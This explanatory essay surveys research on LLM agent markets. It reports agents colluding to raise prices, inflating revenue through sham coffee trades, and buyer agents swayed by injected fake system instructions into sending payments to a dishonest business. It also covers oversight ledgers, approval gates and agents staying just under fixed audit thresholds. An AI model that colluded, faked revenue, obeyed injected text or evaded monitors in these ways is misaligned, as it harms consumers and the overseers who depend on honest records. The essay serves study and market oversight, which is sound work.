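Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets in which LLMs set prices for customers, not from auctions for the right to act. Fish and colleagues tested whether pricing agents would keep prices high without being told to collude, and they claim to be the first to run such an experiment, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) later found the same tendency in a market where firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, with average prices ending up 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four largest firms held back production, while the smallest, with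 5% of the market, produced more than the competitive amount and benefited from the high price the others sustained.

How much agents collude depends heavily on the model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports 20 runs for each of four models, with every seller in a market using the same model. Sellers earned substantially more than the competitive profit in all 20 runs with Claude, 18 with Gemini, 10 with DeepSeek and 6 with GPT. The Claude sellers settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods, and in 17 runs it was close to the price a monopolist would charge. The GPT sellers earned this extra profit least often, even though their average price was above the monopoly price.

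In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), sellers could send messages to one another. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100 and five sellers valued it at $80, so the competitive price was $90. Each session lasted 30 rounds. In some sessions, an overseer read the sellers' messages, and the sellers were warned in their prompt that they could lose their licences. In others, the chief executive told sellers in a message that they would be decommissioned if their margins were low.

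| Condition | Average sale price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages made sellers coordinate more and ask for higher prices, but did not make them richer. The averages are consistent with about 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, so the sellers seem to have lost many sales by asking too much, though the uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap. The effect of pressure on prices is much clearer, and the overseer did almost nothing to reduce it. All the sellers in the table ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

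In an agent market, buyers would collude by bidding low. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes two LLM bidders that did this over ten rounds. One cut its bid from 2 to 0.1 as a signal, and the other dropped to 0.2. The first agent then worked out that keeping its bid low would pay better in the long run than retaliating against the other's slightly higher bid. The prompt had told the agents to establish "a low-bid cooperation state", so this shows that they were able to collude, but not that they were inclined to.

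Agreements between LLM agents can also be short-lived. Futurism reported that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 in a vending-machine simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms. Drinks cost them $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

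Some schemes also need a willing partner. When Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000, GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, so that each would book $30,000 in revenue. The table shows how many of three runs included a swap at an inflated price. GPT-6 Astra ran one of the roasters in every run.

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Income target | Income target, stock revalued at the end |
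|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a target, none of the evaluated agents traded with the rival roaster or messaged it. Adding one sentence to the prompt that either warned about audits or banned fraud also stopped the inflated trades.

### Writing for the next buyer

Because an agent earns what the next one bids, it profits from text that makes its work look valuable. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested how easily such text sways LLM buyers. Assistant agents ordered meals or hired contractors for simulated customers, and some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about food poisoning at competitors, or text that imitated system instructions.

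Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but the fake instructions often got GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4.1 already resisted better than GPT-4o.

Buyers of every model also favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never taking the third. Even Sonnet 4.5, which resisted false claims, always took the first offer in some conditions instead of comparing prices. An auction avoids this problem at the moment of sale, because a program compares all the bids at once.

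The text can also determine who gets to bid. In *Market-Bench* (2026), a simulated supply chain unrelated to *MarketBench*, a seller's marketing text determines which consumers see its goods. Wake-up prompts give text a similar role in Economy of Minds, where an unsupported claim to have checked a solution could make a high bidder eligible.

In Gemp and colleagues' market, an agent would gain most by persuading the assessor, which scores the agents before they bid. Suppose the agent that writes the final answer bids the same number as its score. A search agent could then earn 3 more, without finding anything new, by writing that the evidence is complete and so raising that score from 6 to 9. Gemp and colleagues did not test this.

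The bidding networks would eventually learn that a score of 9 had become less reliable and bid less, but the lower price would also hurt honest agents. Suppose sound work is worth 10, empty work is worth nothing, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers should then bid at most 9 if a tenth of the work is empty, and at most 5 if half is. At a price of 5, an honest agent with costs of 6 has to leave. The economist George Akerlof described this process in the used-car market, where bad cars ("lemons") drive out good ones.

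Agents can benefit from each other's persuasion without agreeing to cooperate. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of LLM shopping agents. Their strategies reinforced each other and harmed consumers.

### One owner, many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 LLM sellers and 12 LLM buyers. One dishonest owner controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. These sellers all sold poor cars as better ones, and each wrote its advertisements in a different style. A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of them fell below 0.3, the owner retired that seller's name and opened a new one with a reputation of 0.8.

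With three false sellers, the owner took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, still far below its 75% share of the sellers. The buyers avoided most of the bad cars, but they also bought less. Bids fell from about ten per round to about six, perhaps partly because only three honest sellers were left. With six false sellers, prompting buyers to check each price against the claimed quality cut the owner's share of revenue by about 30%.

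In an agent market, wealth serves as a kind of reputation, and re-entry after bankruptcy resets it. Economy of Minds resets it deliberately by replacing a bankrupt agent with a corrected version, which is reasonable when one developer runs the whole population. But if outside owners could enter agents and choose their bids, an owner could use new agents to overpay the owner's other agents. With a starting wealth of 20, each disposable agent could transfer up to 20 to a permanent one before going bankrupt.

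False names also make competition look stronger than it is. Gemp and colleagues' argument that no owner would clone a profitable agent holds only if the clones compete. An owner whose agents are the only two buyers at a link could have one bid almost nothing and the other stay out, leaving the link with a single buyer again. The welfare guarantee in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* rises with the number of strong bidders, but a second strong bidder adds nothing to it if the same owner controls both.

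Owners can use multiple names to get around other rules too. Under the subsidised second-price auction, an idle agent could profit by repeatedly buying the turn from itself. A ban on winning twice in a row would stop a single agent from doing this, but not an owner with two agents. Counting accounts instead of owners can also greatly understate concentration. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026), tracing accounts to their owners raised measured concentration by 247.5%.

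### Looking past the next sale

In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is the safest strategy only for an agent that considers just the current transaction. Gemp and colleagues point out that Chang and colleagues' proof needs this assumption, and the bidding networks Gemp and colleagues built are also short-sighted. An LLM that bids for its owner's long-term profit need not be short-sighted.

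For example, a turn might be worth 10 to two agents that normally bid about 9. One of them starts bidding 12 and loses 2 per task. Its rival wins nothing, pays rent of 1 per task and goes bankrupt after 15 tasks. The survivor has lost 30, but it can now bid 1 and gain 9 per task, so it is ahead after four more tasks. Qi and colleagues' proof that overbidders go bankrupt assumes that bids never change, so it does not apply here. The plan would still fail if a new rival arrived within those four tasks.

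Karten and colleagues observed a similar outcome among firms that had no apparent plan. In their other simulation, five firms sold the same product for 365 days, and each customer bought from the cheapest of three firms chosen at random. With Gemini 3 Flash, firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 87% went bankrupt. The survivors then charged 3.4 times the unit cost. With GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, none did, and the price settled at 1.9 times the unit cost.

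The price war got worse when customers saw more prices. When each customer compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five were instructed to keep their prices above cost. LLM sellers therefore do not reliably collude, and some compete so hard that they ruin the market.

Foresight can also sustain a cartel. Suppose two sellers share a profit of 10 per round while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns nearly 10 once, then nothing if the other retaliates. A seller that keeps the agreement earns 5 every round, and so has earned more in total by the third round. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) compares "patient" agents with "myopic" ones and finds that pairs of identical patient agents sustain prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents weaken this effect, although a difference in model size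 alone does little.

CoffeeBench's roasters planned several weeks ahead. After their swap, one of them turned down both retailers' orders on days 14 and 15, because roasting would have used up the $12,000 kilogram and turned its price into an expense. Swaps became rare when the simulation began to revalue stock at the end of each run. Instead, the two GPT-6 Astra agents stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers near the end and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

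### What understanding can prevent

The same abilities can protect a market. Claude Sonnet 5.5 turned down the revenue swap because it had "no real economic substance", while no rule in a classifier system could reject a payment for being part of a dishonest deal. The Sonnet 4.6 firms also avoided a ruinous price war without special instructions.

Understanding also helps agents do the work itself. In Economy of Minds' accelerator-design task, agents looked for efficient ways to run 24 neural-network operations on a specialised chip. The score combined energy and time, and lower was better. DOSA, a method without an LLM, averaged 80.2, a single LLM agent averaged 43.1, and the economy averaged 39.3. The economy's best solutions repeatedly used a pattern that chip designers already know to be effective, though nobody had given the agents a template for it. The single agent achieved about nine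 tenths of the economy's improvement over DOSA, so most of that improvement probably came from the LLM's knowledge and not from the market.

Strategic bidding is also less of a concern when one developer owns every agent. If one agent underpays another, the developer gains nothing and loses accurate information about which agents are useful. In Economy of Minds, the executor's published starting prompt tells it to complete the next part of the problem, not to accumulate wealth. Even an agent that tried to bid strategically would be limited, because models misjudge their own chances of success and their costs.

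Selection could still produce collusion among agents that have no motive to collude. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a program repeatedly rewrote agents' prompts to increase profit. Average profit changed little, but prices became steadier and the agents shared the profit more evenly. The new prompts instructed agents to keep stable discounts relative to one another and avoid ties, and the behaviour carried over to markets outside the training set. Economy of Minds also rewrites and copies the prompts of profitable agents. Those prompts do not set bids, so selection there would be more likely to spread text that benefits particular partners.

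Running every agent on the same model can also lower prices without any intent to collude. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* shows that sellers in a first-price auction earn less when bids rise and fall together. Suppose each of two agents bids 4 half the time and 10 half the time. If their bids are independent, at least one agent bids 10 in three auctions out of four, and the seller receives 8.50 on average. If a shared model makes both agents bid high or low together, the seller's average falls to 7, even though each agent still bids 4 and 10 equally often.

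## What should overseers measure and restrict?

An agent market produces a numerical record of every turn, including who bid, who won and who was paid. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening. Transaction records therefore matter more as overseers can learn less from agents' visible reasoning. Each old failure suggests a check on those records, but researchers have tried few of these checks on LLM agents.

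| Old failure | Check | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic rules | Replace one agent and compare the results | Qi and colleagues removed whole parts of their system; testing single agents is an inference |
| Created money | Reconcile total wealth with recorded payoffs, charges and grants | Baum and Durdanovic showed that leaks do harm; routine reconciliation is an inference |
| Bid inflation | Compare each bid with the income it brings | Gemp and colleagues did so in their translation market |
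| Short chains | Track the share of the payoff that reaches early agents | Gemp and colleagues followed these payments in the same market |
| Lost exceptions | Plant rare faults and count how many get through | An inference |
| Too few rivals | Count the separate owners bidding for each turn | Gemp and colleagues varied the number of bidders; counting owners is an inference |

### A ledger with a parasite in it

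Suppose a solver, a checker and a submitter handle ten tasks with fixed bids under the first-price rule. The solver pays the house 3 for the first turn and drafts an answer. The checker pays the solver 5, and the submitter pays the checker 7 and submits the answer. A correct answer earns 10, and eight of the ten are correct. The checker is a parasite that never reads the draft and always adds the line "checked, correct".

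| | Solver | Checker | Submitter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting wealth | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Paid for turns | −30 | −50 | −70 | −150 |
| Received from the next agent | 50 | 70 | 0 | 120 |
| Payoffs | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Rent | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Final wealth | 38 | 38 | 28 | 104 |

Total wealth should change only through entries that the rules allow:

change in wealth = payoffs + declared grants − first bids − rent − running costs − balances of deleted agents

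In this case, payoffs add 80, first bids remove 30 and rent removes 6, which explains the whole rise of 44. If the final total had been 124, the overseer would have had to find the source of the other 20, which might, for example, have been a new agent's unrecorded starting wealth. For Economy of Minds, the overseer also needs to record the wealth reset before each rerun.

The total can be correct even when a transfer is wrong. If a fault moved 10 from the solver to the checker, the sum would stay at 104, so the overseer also has to match every receipt to a sale.

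This ledger passes both tests, and the parasite ties for richest agent. The bids also show no sign of a bubble, since each agent bids less than it earns per turn and the last bid of 7 is below the average payoff of 8. But ten tasks are too few to be sure, because chance alone could easily move the average payoff by 1.

The solver's share of the payoffs is a better clue. The solver receives 50 of the 80 in payoffs, or about 63%. If the submitter bought directly from the solver at the same price, the solver would receive 70, or about 88%. But a low share can also come from bid shading or an honest checker's margin, so it is only a reason to investigate.

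Measured concentration depends on whether the overseer counts wins across all turns or at each step. If three agents each win a third of all turns, control looks evenly spread, even if each step is always won by the same agent. A record of winners also doesn't show whether that agent had a rival. The overseer needs the losing bids as well, grouped by owner, to find steps where one owner has no real competition.

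### What happens without the agent?

An agent's wealth reflects what the payment rule rewards, which may not be how much the agent helped. To find out which agents helped, an overseer has to change which agents are on the team and see whether the results change.

Qi and colleagues prove that in a workflow without loops, an agent's payment matches its marginal contribution, apart from a baseline set by later work. The proof assumes that the next bid equals the value of the work that remains. The example breaks this assumption because the solver's draft sold for 5 when its expected payoff was 8, and the checker kept part of the difference.

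Deleting a parasitic checker could make it look indispensable. If the submitter's wake-up prompt requires a completed check, the submitter never becomes eligible and the team solves nothing. A better test replaces the checker with a program that writes "checked, correct" for free. The team still solves eight tasks, so the checker added nothing. If an honest checker had raised the score to nine, the same replacement would have lowered it to eight.

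Duplicates cause the opposite error. If two honest checkers catch the same mistake, removing either one changes nothing, and an overseer might dismiss both. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which agents could join the team. Each checker would then get credit for half a task. With 20 agents there are more than a million possible teams, so an overseer could test only a sample.

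Some researchers use removal-based credit to train LLM teams, but few apply it to individual messages. Zhang found only one method that explicitly estimates what would have happened without a particular message.

Small effects take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, an overseer needs about 1,100 tasks with the agent and 1,100 without it. Running the same tasks both ways would reduce the number, but testing every agent would still be expensive, so it makes sense to start with the richest agents and those that win most often.

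For the agent needed once in 500 tasks, the overseer has to plant the fault.

### Harm that nobody in the market pays for

Suppose two agents bid for the job of freeing up storage space. The careless agent would spend 3 less than the careful one, but it would destroy another team's files, worth 30. If the grader rewards only the space freed, the careless agent can outbid the careful one by up to 3, so the market will favour it. Charging it 30 for the files would let the careful agent outbid it instead.

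Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose it for agent markets. One of their examples is a database that many agents search. Text that largely duplicates existing entries makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so an agent would pay a high fee to add it and a low fee to add new, verifiable information. They acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful, so the fee would have to reflect the value of information for each kind of problem.

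Some auctions already charge winners for their effects on others. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) describes the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price principle in this way. But the mechanism calculates the charge from participants' bids, so it leaves out the harm to the team that loses its files, because that team never bid.

A tax also works only if the overseer can trace the damage. If it traces the damage one time in ten, it must charge 300 each time to average 30. But an agent with a wealth of 20 can lose at most 20 before it is bankrupt, so the charge averages only 2 per task. If carelessness saves the agent 3 per task, it still gains by being careless, ignoring the future income it loses by going bankrupt.

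Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a bond before high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. A bond of 300 would restore the full penalty in the example. A new agent with a wealth of 20 couldn't afford it, so its owner or an insurer would have to provide the money.

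A bidding market also penalises an agent for stopping a harmful action. Suppose an agent detects that the next step would delete a customer database, so it buys the turn for 6 and halts the task. It loses the 6 because no later agent buys its work and the halted task earns no payoff. The agents that prepared the deletion have already sold their work and keep the money.

Training offers little help so far. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method in his collection that explicitly trains a team to decide when to stop.

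### Who should pay the checkers?

The natural solution is to pay for halts with money from outside the market. The same money could support checkers for rare faults, since these checkers cannot earn enough from ordinary sales to cover their rent.

Deciding how to pay checkers is harder. A flat wage keeps a checker solvent, but it pays the same whether or not the checker reads the draft. A reward for each objection encourages false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and a checker catches nine of them but also objects to 50 harmless ones. With a reward of 10 per objection, it earns 90 for catching harm and 500 for false alarms.

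Charging the checker 1 for each false alarm would leave it with 40 overall, while an agent that objected to everything would lose 890. But someone has to judge which objections were right, and once an action is halted, there is no damage to examine.

Planted faults avoid this difficulty because the overseer knows the answer. If one task in 20 contained a planted fault and catching it earned 20, a perfect checker would earn an average of 1 per task, enough to cover a rent of 1. But a checker might learn to recognise planted faults and ignore real ones.

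Whoever judges the checkers should also be somewhat independent of them. Zhang warns that when an LLM judge comes from the same family as the agents it scores, both can drift together until the score is uninformative. Economy of Minds runs all its agents on one model, so a judge built on that model might miss the same errors they do. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply AI judges and strict tests of the judges' performance.

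Paying for verification from outside the market brings back some of the central planning that the market was supposed to replace, because someone has to decide how much verification is enough without help from prices. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists how to price and subsidise verification among the field's open problems.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest safety certificates that command higher prices. They argue that without certificates, careful agents could lose to cheaper rivals because safety checks take time and computing power. In a sequential auction, though, the next buyer values what it can resell, so a certificate raises the price only if later agents or the grader reward it.

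The case for funding checkers from outside the market is strongest where the damage would fall on outsiders or where halting would end the task. The market can pay for a checker that catches ordinary mistakes, because it raises the expected payoff, as long as buyers can tell a real check from an empty one.

### Permissions that should not be for sale

Bankruptcy corrects an agent only after it has done damage. The agent in the earlier example, which overbid by 0.5, would act about 40 times before going broke. That may be tolerable if it writes bad drafts of a report, but not if it deletes databases. The highest bidder may also be the agent that most overestimates the value of deleting a database.

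Overseers could use the auction to choose who proposes an action and a separate gate to decide whether it runs. The gate would ignore bids and wealth. Tomašev and colleagues propose that humans check outputs such as code execution, financial transactions and outside communications before they affect real systems. They would also tie each agent's permissions to a registered role. If winning a turn gave an agent no new permissions, an agent registered as a data analyst could not gain the ability to run code by outbidding other agents.

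Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that higher bids by personal assistants might need extra approval. This makes sense for protecting a user's budget, but the size of a bid is a poor guide to how dangerous an action is. An agent might bid 1 for the right to delete a database and 50 for the right to write a harmless report.

The main objection to an approval gate is the reviewers' workload. If agents take 1,000 actions an hour and each review takes five minutes, one person can barely keep up with reviewing 1% of the actions. Reviewing 10% would take more than eight people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers.

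Agents could also reach an irreversible result through steps that each look reversible. For example, one agent moves files to a temporary folder, and another empties temporary folders every night. A gate that checks only for the word "delete" would catch the second agent's routine job but miss the first agent's decision to move the files there.

Holding deletions or payments for a day would give people time to undo them, so fewer actions would need approval. Actions that cannot be undone once they happen, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, are the clearest candidates to keep out of the auction.

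### Is an orchestrator easier to oversee?

With a central orchestrator, an overseer can check a single log to see which agent the orchestrator chose for each task, and sometimes why. The overseer can also change the orchestrator's instructions or switch it off. In a market, many separate bids determine which agent acts, and correcting one bidder may give the turn to another with the same fault.

Qi and colleagues point out that an orchestrator is also a performance bottleneck and a single point of failure. If it fails on 1% of tasks, the whole team fails on those tasks. A market isn't necessarily safer, though. If a task takes five steps, with one capable agent at each, and each agent independently fails 1% of the time, the market fails on nearly 5% of tasks. A second capable agent at every step would cut this to about 0.05% if the failures were independent and the market could detect a failure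 and switch agents. But agents that run on the same model probably share many failures.

The market's central parts are the auction program, the grader and, in Gemp and colleagues' language tasks, the assessor. An overseer should inspect these first, since a fault in any of them can affect every agent.

Orchestrators can also create free riders. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system with a reward for good results and smaller bonuses for working in parallel and for finishing assigned subtasks. Zhang explains that a simple bonus for parallel work can lead an orchestrator to create agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot used the finishing bonus to counter this, and reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training.

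A system with a single decision point can still produce a record that is hard to follow. Moonshot reports that K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 agents over 1,500 steps. A person could read the orchestrator's instructions but would struggle to keep track of every assignment.

For a small team working on high-stakes tasks, being able to inspect and stop one controller seems more valuable than a market's flexibility. The argument for a market is stronger when different owners supply the agents, because any single owner's orchestrator may lack the information or authority to direct them all.

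### Who is responsible when nobody assigned the work?

Responsibility is fairly simple in Economy of Minds, because one developer runs every agent and chose the payment rule, the grader and the permissions. The developer is still responsible for that setup even though an auction assigns the work.

Responsibility for harm is harder to assign in an open market. Suppose a search agent finds a password, a planning agent includes it in a plan, and an executing agent uses it to enter a private system. Three companies own the agents, a fourth runs the auction, and a fifth supplied the model. The ledger shows that each agent paid the one before it, but payments alone do not show who caused the harm. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists dividing liability between such parties as one of the problems that still need methods.

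One option is to hold the owner of the last agent liable, since that agent took the harmful action and its owner can pay more than the agent's remaining wealth. Lower prices could also pass the charge back to earlier agents. If the last agent expects a careless plan to cost it 30, it should bid 30 less for that plan, and the planner earns less. This requires repeated sales and a buyer that can recognise careless plans, and it cannot spread the cost of a rare disaster fairly.

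Strict liability might also discourage owners, especially small companies, from deploying useful agents. An owner could write a sound agent and still face a large claim because of how it interacted with strangers' agents. Insurance would spread this risk, and insurers could charge more for agents with weak controls. However, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes pricing and pooling agents' operational risk as another open problem.

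*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends treating a coordinated group of agents as one legally accountable entity, much as the law treats a company, so an injured person would not have to identify the agent at fault. But agents in an open auction may work together only once, which leaves nobody obvious to hold the group's assets. Making the market operator liable first, with the right to recover money from the owners, would give the injured person someone to sue and give the operator a reason to keep good records and exclude owners who cannot pay. However, operators might admit only large, established owners, which would reduce competition.

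Governments have begun to address this question. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents holds organisations legally accountable for their agents' behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started work on standards for agent security and testing in February 2026, and planned a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation.

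### Proposed rules for agent markets

All these liability rules require knowing who owns each agent. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including those that other agents create, a permanent cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner. *Virtual Agent Economies* adds that regulators might ban transactions with unregistered agents. Registration would make it harder for one owner to pose as several rivals, though owners could still form cartels.

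The same paper proposes three levels of oversight, all using a tamper-proof record. Automated monitors would watch the market continuously, and other automated systems could freeze suspicious accounts or transactions. Human experts would handle only the most serious or unfamiliar cases. This saves human time, but it depends on the automated levels detecting unfamiliar cases.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when a risk indicator passes a limit, for example when the number of transactions suddenly rises. A bubble in a sequential auction might not trigger that breaker, because bids can double while the number of turns per task stays the same. Comparing the last bids with recent payoffs would detect a bubble more directly.

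Some of the paper's proposals could also harm the markets described earlier. The paper suggests small taxes on interactions between agents to discourage spam, though it acknowledges that they carry risks. A 5% tax on every sale would shrink credit just as a discount of 0.95 does, so it could bring back short chains. A fixed fee for each bid would discourage spam without taking a share of every sale.

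The paper also recommends looking for circular payments as a sign of collusion. This would catch two agents that sell each other worthless work at high prices. But payments would also be circular if a solver sold a draft to a checker, then bought it back to make corrections. To tell the cases apart, an overseer could replace the second agent's contribution with a stock message and see whether the final result gets worse.

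Agents may also learn where the limits are. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, and therefore favour hidden triggers that change, as in financial audits. But honest owners could not then tell in advance whether their agents would trigger an investigation. Publishing the rules while hiding the timing and choice of tests would be a reasonable compromise.

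*Virtual Agent Economies* says that many of its proposed measures still need practical development, and it recommends supervised pilot markets with limited tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy use. A pilot's designers could plant a parasite and a money leak, then record how many tasks pass before the overseers find each one.
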